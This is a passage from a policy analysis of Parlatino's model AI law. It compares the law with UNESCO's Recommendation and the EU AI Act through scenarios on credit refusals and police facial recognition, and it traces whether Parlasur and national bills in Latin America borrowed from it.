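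One could argue that UNESCO's limits apply anyway, because Article 2 requires operators to respect the Note's sources. By the same argument, the prohibitions in the European Commission's 2021 proposal would apply too. But a judge would probably hesitate to punish anyone for breaching a rule that does not appear in the statute itself.

### The Asilomar Principles and military AI

The Note reproduces in full the 23 Asilomar Principles, which came out of a January 2017 conference of AI researchers and other experts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised the conference. A footnote mistakenly divides the principles into three groups of five, but the original has 13 in the group on ethics and values.

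Three of the principles concern much larger dangers than anything in the articles:

- Principle 18 calls for avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.
- Principle 21 calls for planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected impact of a risk, especially a catastrophic or existential one.
- Principle 22 calls for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number.

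Principle 21 is based on the same idea as risk tiers, that precautions should increase with the possible harm. But it doesn't specify who estimates the impact or who must do the planning.

The principles were introduced as "important reference points", and Article 5 names them among the foundations for the rights that a national AI law should protect. A legislator should therefore bear them in mind. But they are not rules, because none of the rights in Article 5 corresponds to principles 18, 21 or 22, and the law creates no infringement that would let the authority punish a developer for ignoring them.

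Principle 8 also changed when it was copied. In the English original, autonomous systems involved in judicial decisions should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. The Spanish version keeps "judicial" in the heading but drops it from the sentence, so the sentence covers any decision. If it were binding, this wider version would help a person refused a loan by such a system.

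Parlatino's minutes record that Charbonet assured legislators on 7 March 2024 that the law covered the military use of AI. The weapons principle is also relevant to this assurance, which had some basis in the text. Under Article 3, the law should apply to all activities of the state, with no exception for the armed forces, whereas the EU AI Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. The background section also describes the danger of autonomous weapons.

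But the text contains no rule that a military commander could apply. One could argue that the right to human review forbids a weapon to choose its own targets, since such a choice certainly affects a person's rights. However, the drafters took that right from a declaration about the digital world, and a review after the strike would be useless. The draft of 7 March may have contained more, but the posted file is dated only five days later, and there is no sign that anyone removed a military provision in between. Charbonet's claim is true of the law's scope and its discussion of dangers, but the law has no specific rule on weapons.

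### The EU AI Act and its current timetable

The EU AI Act is binding, and its duties depend on what a system is for. It prohibits a short list of practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation, and places detailed duties on high-risk systems. These include safety components in products such as medical devices, as well as systems for the uses listed in Annex III. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of listed uses. The Act places light duties or none on most other systems.

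The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers must document these models, and providers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act's explanatory recitals mention models that copy themselves as one such risk, so part of what Asilomar principle 22 recommends is already a legal concern in Europe. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the compliance company Legiscope.

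The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026. The dates below come from that regulation and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
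| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |
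| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Omnibus postponed the most demanding duties but kept the existing prohibitions and added new ones, which cover only sexual material. A provider whose system was not intended to make such material can still be liable if the result was foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards were inadequate. The new bans are narrower than the criminal penalties Goñi had sought for damaging false images, but they are specific enough to enforce.

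### A refusal of credit or a public benefit

Suppose that a bank's software refuses someone a loan, or a welfare agency's software refuses someone a benefit.

Under the model law, the applicant could demand an explanation and human review, and seek reparation for any harm. Beforehand, the bank or agency would have to take some steps against bias and give some information about risks. It would not have to test the software, keep records of its decisions or notify the authority.

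The duty to prevent bias could be hard to fulfil. Testing whether software treats women or an ethnic minority worse usually requires data on sex or ethnicity, and privacy law may restrict the use of such data. The European Union's Omnibus allows companies and agencies to use sensitive data, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, including anonymised data, would not be enough. Parlatino's text contains no such permission, and paragraph 7.9 directs the authority to promote anonymisation in all databases.

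The applicant could not enforce UNESCO's Recommendation in court, but it describes better treatment in more detail. The bank or agency should tell people when AI has informed a decision and give reasons for decisions that affect their rights. People should also be able to put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the result, a power that Parlatino's text does not guarantee. The agency should complete an ethical impact assessment before using the software.

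Most of the EU AI Act's requirements apply before a decision is made. The Act treats credit assessment as high-risk, along with decisions about who gets public benefits, which fall under what the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls access to essential services. The developer must manage the system's risks, examine its training data for bias, prepare technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The bank or agency must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use and tell applicants that it is using the system. Under Article 86, an applicant who is refused can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An applicant who wants compensation or human review would have to rely on other laws, such as the GDPR. Parlatino's law, at least as written, is more generous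 on both compensation and human review.

Most of these protections do not yet apply in the EU, though. The right in Article 86 starts on 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them do not apply until December 2027, so people probably cannot use it before then. A credit-scoring system already on the market by December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling copies of the same model. An older benefits system has until August 2030 to comply.

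### Live facial recognition by police

Suppose police cameras in a public square compare every passing face with a list of wanted people. The software wrongly matches a woman, and officers detain her.

Under the model law, the police would not need a permit or an impact assessment before turning on the cameras. The woman could invoke her right to privacy and demand that a human review the match. She might also obtain reparation under Article 10, which covers damage from AI used without consent. That rule fits her case better than most because nobody asked her permission. But the police could reply that they do not need consent to look for criminals, an argument the law does not address.

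Residents could try to stop the cameras before the first scan, because the fast court action in Article 9 covers imminent threats to rights. This is the model law's best chance of preventing harm, but someone would have to learn of the plan and persuade a judge that it was unlawful, without a specific rule on facial recognition to cite.

UNESCO's Recommendation is clearer. It says that AI should not be used for mass surveillance and that the police should assess a system's effects before deploying it. People could disagree about whether a search for one missing child is mass surveillance when the cameras have to scan everybody. Either way, the Recommendation is not binding, so the woman could not sue the police for ignoring it.

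The EU AI Act bans police from using live biometric identification in public places, with what the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls three narrow exceptions. Police may use it to search for certain victims of crime, including missing persons (recital reproduced by Springlex). They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years (wording of both exceptions reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

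Even then, national law must allow the use, and the police must assess its effects on fundamental rights, register the system and obtain authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start using the system and request authorisation within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data, according to a recital reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX. No decision that harms a person legally may depend on the match alone, so the woman could challenge her detention if the officers had no other evidence against her.

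This protection has a significant gap. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the Act's ban covers live identification but not searches of recorded footage. A police force could film the square and search the recording that evening under looser rules, most of which do not apply until December 2027. Still, the Act requires police to justify live scanning before it starts, which neither Parlatino's articles nor UNESCO's Recommendation can compel them to do.

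### Rights after the event or duties beforehand

Countries with weak regulators have a good reason to prefer a rights-based law, because people can claim rights in existing courts. A system like the EU's needs technical standards, bodies that can certify products and a staffed authority. The EU cited delays in standards and national authorities when it postponed its own obligations for high-risk AI. Bolivia or Curaçao could hardly be expected to run a similar system when EU members could not get ready in time. José Lenin Rogel Villacís, an Ecuadorian assembly member, told the March 2024 meeting that many countries in the region had not yet brought AI into their legislation or closed the gap in access, according to Parlatino's minutes.

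A right helps only people who know about the decision and have the time and money to challenge it. A family that loses a benefit needs the money this month. A successful claim may correct one refusal when the same software has produced thousands of others. Live facial recognition leaves even less time for a challenge, and a recital of the EU AI Act, reproduced by DATUREX, refers to the limited opportunities to check or correct its results.

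López Cabrera gave the March meeting another reason for acting early. He said technicians in the region import models and apply them unchanged, although the parameters for diagnosing an 80-year-old in rural Panama differ from those for an 80-year-old in Switzerland. A hospital that had to test the software on local patients first might well discover that problem, which a patient would be unlikely to discover through a right to an explanation.

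The shortage of capacity is therefore a strong reason not to copy the EU's certification system, but it hardly justifies rejecting all duties imposed in advance. A ban on a few uses needs no certifying body, though someone has to enforce it. The EU's first prohibitions applied 18 months before enforcement began. A government could also require its own agencies to publish a short impact assessment before buying an AI system, much as UNESCO recommends. Either measure would add only a few paragraphs to the model law. Reading the assessments would probably cost far less than the training programmes in Article 7.

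## Whether national bills and regional bodies have used it

The best evidence that legislators used the model law is a bill or report that cites it, but they could have used it without acknowledging it. Copied wording is nearly as good, unless the bill and the model law both copied it from a third text, which is a real possibility because Parlatino's drafters took so much from elsewhere. A legislator's involvement in both texts shows only an opportunity to borrow. Resemblance alone proves very little because it could be a coincidence, since almost every text on AI calls for transparency, privacy and human oversight.

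One regional document cites the model law and copies from it, but no national bill is known to do either. Four Spanish-language web searches, two covering the region and one each for Mexico and Panama, found no citation in a national bill. The searches did not cover the bills' full explanatory memoranda, where sponsors are most likely to credit their sources, so a citation may still exist. They also found no AI bill from Ecuador or Paraguay, though either country may well have one.

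### What Parlasur borrowed

The clearest use of the model law is in *Uso ético y responsable de la inteligencia artificial* (Recommendation 03/2026), a ten-article recommendation from Parlasur, the parliament of the Mercosur trade bloc. Parlasur addressed it, dated 27 April 2026, to the Common Market Council, Mercosur's highest decision-making body.

Parlasur's preamble cites the model law as its source for AI's main ethical challenges and repeats all five from the Conceptual Note's list, four of them almost word for word. The exception is privacy, where Parlatino's text calls for the ethical use of personal data and Parlasur's calls for people to provide their data voluntarily and knowingly. Parlasur's wording is slightly better because it is easier to check whether someone agreed than whether a use was ethical.

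Parlatino took this list of challenges from a training company's blog. An endnote in Parlatino's text identifies the post as Pablo Huet's "Ética en la Inteligencia Artificial" (2023), on the OpenWebinars site. Parlasur credits only Parlatino, so its readers would naturally assume that a parliamentary body had identified the challenges. The *Declaración sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), Parlatino's statement from the July conference, also uses Huet's wording when it warns that biased data can perpetuate discrimination instead of eliminating it.

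Three regional parliamentary texts now contain material from one blog post. The post is a reasonable introduction to the subject, but two parliaments have repeated Huet's question about who is responsible when a self-driving car causes an accident without answering it.

The articles contain further borrowing, which Parlasur does not acknowledge:

- Under Parlatino's Article 6, each country chooses the Competent Authority according to its "constitutional and institutional structure". Parlasur's Article 5.2 has the same sentence, with "Member State" in place of "country".
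- Parlatino's Article 1 offers countries basic material for judgment when legislating on AI. Parlasur's Article 1 offers them basic guidelines for the same purpose, in a sentence built the same way.
- Paragraph 7.4 of both texts promotes the teaching of AI "within the principles and rights" of the document.

The sentence on the authority is the best evidence of copying, because it does not come from UNESCO or the European Union. It also fits badly in Parlasur's text. Article 5.1 provides for an authority to regulate AI "in MERCOSUR", which sounds like a single regional body, but the next paragraph leaves the choice to each state.

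Other similarities are weaker evidence. Both texts use nearly identical words to distinguish AI software from AI built into devices, but both attribute the distinction to the European Commission. Both also list UNESCO's values and principles, which either could have taken directly from UNESCO.

Parlasur left out most of what would give people a legal claim. Its recommendation omits fast court action, the right to reparation, sanctions and neurorights. It improves on the model law by explaining each of UNESCO's principles and calling for continuous monitoring of AI systems in proportion to their risks. It would also have humans make the final decision on medical diagnoses and treatment, and it asks governments to retrain and protect workers threatened by automation.

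Parlasur could have learned of the model law well before 2026. A report by the Paraguayan deputy Liz Acosta, published by Cámara de Diputados de Paraguay (2024), lists Parlasur among the participants in the July 2024 conference where Charbonet presented the law. It is plausible, but not proven, that someone then took the text from Panama to Montevideo.

The practical effect is small so far. A recommendation does not oblige Mercosur's governments to do anything, so one non-binding text has cited another.

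### National laws and bills

Many national proposals are too old to have drawn on Parlatino's model law. Access Now's *Radiografía normativa* (2024) covers bills that existed by 1 December 2023 in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. Parlatino's commission had decided to draft the model law only two months before that date.

Peru enacted its AI law in July 2023, before that decision. Its government approved the implementing regulations in 2025, so the model law could have influenced them, but only within the limits of the 2023 law.

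El Salvador's 2025 law came after the model law but has a different purpose. A regional survey by IT en línea (2025) describes it as a law to promote AI and competitiveness, with a national agency that leads the sector and encourages its growth. The authority in Parlatino's model law would also promote AI, but it would punish infringements and protect a long list of rights as well. The wish to attract an industry explains El Salvador's law better than the influence of a regional text on ethics does.

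Legislators in Brazil and Chile worked from models other than Parlatino's. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (2025) reports that Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 combines ethics, rights and risk in line with the EU AI Act. According to the same report, Chile's bill is based on a comparative study that considered UNESCO's Recommendation and the EU model. Both bills use risk tiers, which Parlatino's articles do not contain.

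Panama is a better test, because Parlatino has its headquarters there and presented the draft in Panama City twice in 2024. *IA generativa, regulaciones y ética del comunicador social y dueños de medios* (González González, 2025) describes three proposals that were before the Panamanian assembly in September 2025. Bill 181 began as a citizen's proposal in 2023, before the model law existed. Deputy Manuel Cheng and seven colleagues filed the later version in August 2024, while Parlatino's comment period was still open. It would promote AI as well as regulate it, and set up a high-level commission.

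Preliminary Bill 16, from the deputy Ernesto Cedeño, would restrict the use of AI by people under 18. This is almost the opposite of paragraph 7.4 of Parlatino's model law, which would put AI on the school curriculum. The bill would also require employers who abolish jobs because of AI to move the workers to an equal or better post for at least six months, a protection the model law doesn't include.

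Preliminary Bill 53, a three-page citizen's proposal on digital rights, comes closer to the model law. It covers transparent algorithms, data protection and decisions that affect people's rights, as does Article 5 of the model law. Many other texts cover the same subjects, so the overlap does not show that the bill drew on the model law.

Panama's most advanced proposal is Bill 588, on "adaptive governance". The National Assembly's agenda listed it for second debate on 13 August 2026 (Asamblea Nacional de Panamá, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the bill's approach as based on risk and evidence, with "sandboxes" in which companies can test AI under supervision. Neither this approach nor the sandboxes come from the articles of Parlatino's model law.

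In Argentina, the sponsors of one bill, Cámara de Diputados de Argentina's *Marco Normativo y de Desarrollo de los Sistemas de IA* (2025), probably drew directly on UNESCO's Recommendation. The bill's aims begin with a framework of "values, principles and actions" to guide the state, followed by guidance for individuals, communities and companies, and then human rights and dignity. UNESCO's Recommendation lists its aims in the same order and in very similar words, and Parlatino did not reproduce that list. An earlier bill, Cámara de Diputados de Argentina's *Marco Regulatoria de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), defines AI as any simulation of human intelligence. The idea is similar to Parlatino's definition, but the wording is different.

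Mexican legislators filed at least three bills between April 2025 and February 2026. Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025) carries a proposal by the deputy Gabriela Jiménez Godoy and colleagues for the "ethical, sovereign and inclusive" development of AI. Its title echoes the emphasis on sovereignty in Parlatino's July declaration, but sovereignty is also a favourite theme of the sponsors' party, Morena. In the Senate, Guerra Mena (2025) proposed the *Ley General para el Uso y Control de la Inteligencia Artificial*, with rules for the public and private sectors, and Ruiz Ruiz (2026) proposed the *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*.

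El Cronista's *Adiós inteligencia artificial* describes a Mexican Senate proposal that followed ten months of consultation with experts. The proposal classifies infringements as minor, serious or very serious, and prohibits the use of AI to manipulate voters. The model law leaves the infringements and penalties blank.

ChatGPT wrote most of the memorandum for Costa Rica's 2023 Bill 23.771. The sponsors explain in the published text (Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica, 2026) that they left the chatbot's contributions unaltered because the committee could consult experts and add to them later. A second Costa Rican bill, Bill 24.484, the *Ley para la Implementación de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial (IA)* (Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica, 2025), is further along. The science, technology and education committee adopted a new version of it in October 2025.

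Olaya Requene and Molina Gómez, Colombia's ministers for science and for information technology, sent Congress a bill on ethical and responsible AI (*Por medio de la cual se regula la inteligencia artificial en Colombia*, 2025). The Gaceta del Congreso (2025) published a committee report on Senate Bill 442 the following month. In Venezuela, the National Assembly unanimously passed a 57-article bill at first discussion, according to ALnavío's *El chavismo redactará una ley para regular la inteligencia artificial*. The public did not yet know the bill's contents, so they could not compare it with Parlatino's text.

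The table gives the latest stage found for each bill. Some of the information is more than a year old, and some bills may have advanced, merged or lapsed by December 2026.

| Bill | Date | Latest stage found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 6156-D-2024 | 2024 | Introduced in the lower house | Cámara de Diputados de Argentina |
| Argentina, 2130-D-2025 | 2025 | Introduced in the lower house | Cámara de Diputados de Argentina |
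| Brazil, 2338/2023 | 2023 | Senate approval in December 2024; before the lower house in 2025 | Inter-Parliamentary Union |
| Chile, AI regulation bill | Before Congress by June 2025 | Ready for final debate in the lower house, June 2025 | Inter-Parliamentary Union |
| Colombia, government bill | 7 May 2025 | Introduced in Congress | Olaya Requene and Molina Gómez |
| Colombia, Senate Bill 442 | Gazette of 20 May 2025 | Committee report, 18 June 2025 | Gaceta del Congreso |
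| Costa Rica, 23.771 | 2023 | Introduced | Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica |
| Costa Rica, 24.484 | New text of 23 October 2025 | In committee | Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica |
| Mexico, ethical, sovereign and inclusive AI | 30 April 2025 | Introduced in the lower house | Gaceta Parlamentaria |
| Mexico, use and control of AI | 3 December 2025 | Introduced in the Senate | Guerra Mena |
| Mexico, national AI law | 11 February 2026 | Introduced in the Senate | Ruiz Ruiz |
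| Panama, 181 | 28 August 2024 | Awaiting first debate, September 2025 | González González |
| Panama, preliminary 16 | 19 March 2025; again on 2 July | Awaiting adoption by a committee, September 2025 | González González |
| Panama, preliminary 53 | 11 July 2025 | Awaiting adoption by a committee, September 2025 | González González |
| Panama, 588 | On the agenda by August 2026 | Listed for second debate, 13 August 2026 | Asamblea Nacional de Panamá |
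| Venezuela, 57-article bill | Date not found | Approval at first discussion | ALnavío |

Cheng, Cedeño, Jiménez Godoy, Guerra, Ruiz and José Villarroel, who presented the Venezuelan bill, are not among the model law's nine contributors, so the people behind these bills provide no direct link either. Any of them may have heard about the model law from colleagues in Parlatino. Uruguay and Argentina are the natural places to look for a closer connection, because Rodrigo Goñi, a contributor, sat in the Uruguayan parliament and Ramiro Gutiérrez, who helped present the draft, sat in the Argentine one.

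### What comparative studies have found

Researchers who compare AI laws point mostly to European influence. In 2025, González Mama and colleagues examined whether Latin American countries had replicated foreign models. They mapped laws, bills and international texts that explicitly set rules for developing or using AI, but did not claim to have found them all. They saw a firm trend towards risk-based regulation, with human rights often secondary. They found that no single model dominated yet, but expected the first binding laws of this kind to have a decisive influence on later ones.

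If the study is right, Parlatino's law is at a disadvantage because it takes a rights-based approach in a region moving towards risk-based regulation, and because no country has tested it in practice. The study also cites an estimate that Latin America has contributed only 5% of the world's AI rules, and Africa 2%. A regional model might help correct that imbalance, but Parlatino borrowed much of its text from outside the region.

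IT en línea also treats the EU AI Act as the main reference for the region and finds the most bills in Mexico and Argentina. It criticises this trend as "technopanic", an instinct to control and punish before encouraging innovation. It favours laws like El Salvador's, so its praise for that law is not neutral, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate Europe's influence.

In July 2025 Argentina's library of Congress published a dossier of foreign AI legislation for the country's legislators. Its list covers 15 countries and the European Union but does not name Parlatino (Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación, 2025). The librarians may have left out the model law because it is not in force anywhere. Even so, a deputy who used the dossier to prepare a bill would have found the EU's rules but not Parlatino's, although Argentina is a member of Parlatino.

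These surveys compare general approaches, so they could miss a clause copied from the model law. They are better evidence of which models legislators had in mind, the most prominent of which was Europe's.

### Other regional sources

Legislators who want a regional text also have alternatives to Parlatino's. EL PACCTO 2.0, a programme in which the European Union and Latin American and Caribbean countries cooperate against organised crime, has a model law on AI and crime. Parlatino's posted articles create no criminal offences, so legislators drafting such offences would have little reason to start from them.

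Legislators in the region can also exchange ideas at a series of parliamentary summits. Argentina's Chamber of Deputies organised the first, in Buenos Aires on 14 June 2024, with the secretariat of the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which brings governments, companies and civil society together to discuss internet policy. In the working document published by IGF (2024), the participants called the summit an "unprecedented" initiative to bring the region's parliamentarians together to share good practice on AI legislation. It took place between Parlatino's AI meetings of March and July.

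The summits had reached their fourth edition by 2026. They compete with the model law for legislators' attention, but not as a source of clauses.

### Why a model law may go unused

By the time the model law came out, sponsors in eight countries already had bills, and it is easier to amend an existing text than to start again from someone else's. The model law also offers little help with the difficult parts of drafting, such as deciding which systems need testing or how large the fines should be. The EU AI Act covers both in detail. Costa Rica's experience suggests that a legislator who only wants a first draft can now get one from a chatbot in minutes instead of using the model law.

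The law's origin in an education commission may also have limited its audience. In Panama, Preliminary Bills 16 and 53 were before the committee on government, justice and constitutional affairs in 2025. The committee's members may never have met the colleagues who discussed AI at Parlatino.

Parlatino's defenders could argue that copied clauses are the wrong measure of the law's use, because it was meant to inform legislators' judgment. Legislators do need that help. Participants at the fourth regional summit called AI literacy an urgent priority for legislators, who need it to assess risks and analyse new technology (IGF, 2026). They added that access to information was not enough and that parliaments needed lasting institutional capacity.

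The evidence gives this reply some support. The Cámara de Diputados de Paraguay has a deputy's account of a meeting where Charbonet presented the law, so at least some information about it reached Paraguay. Parlasur also used the model law, mainly to explain the problems of AI in a preamble. But the law's usefulness as an explanatory text depends on the quality of its explanations, and Parlasur could have taken the same list of problems from Huet's blog.

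Any influence the model law has had on legislators would also be hard to detect. A deputy who learned about biased data in Panama in 2024 and asked a question about it at home two years later would leave no citation. The law may therefore have informed legislators, but attendance at a presentation is weak evidence that it did. Better evidence would be speeches, committee questions or explanatory memoranda that draw on the Conceptual Note.
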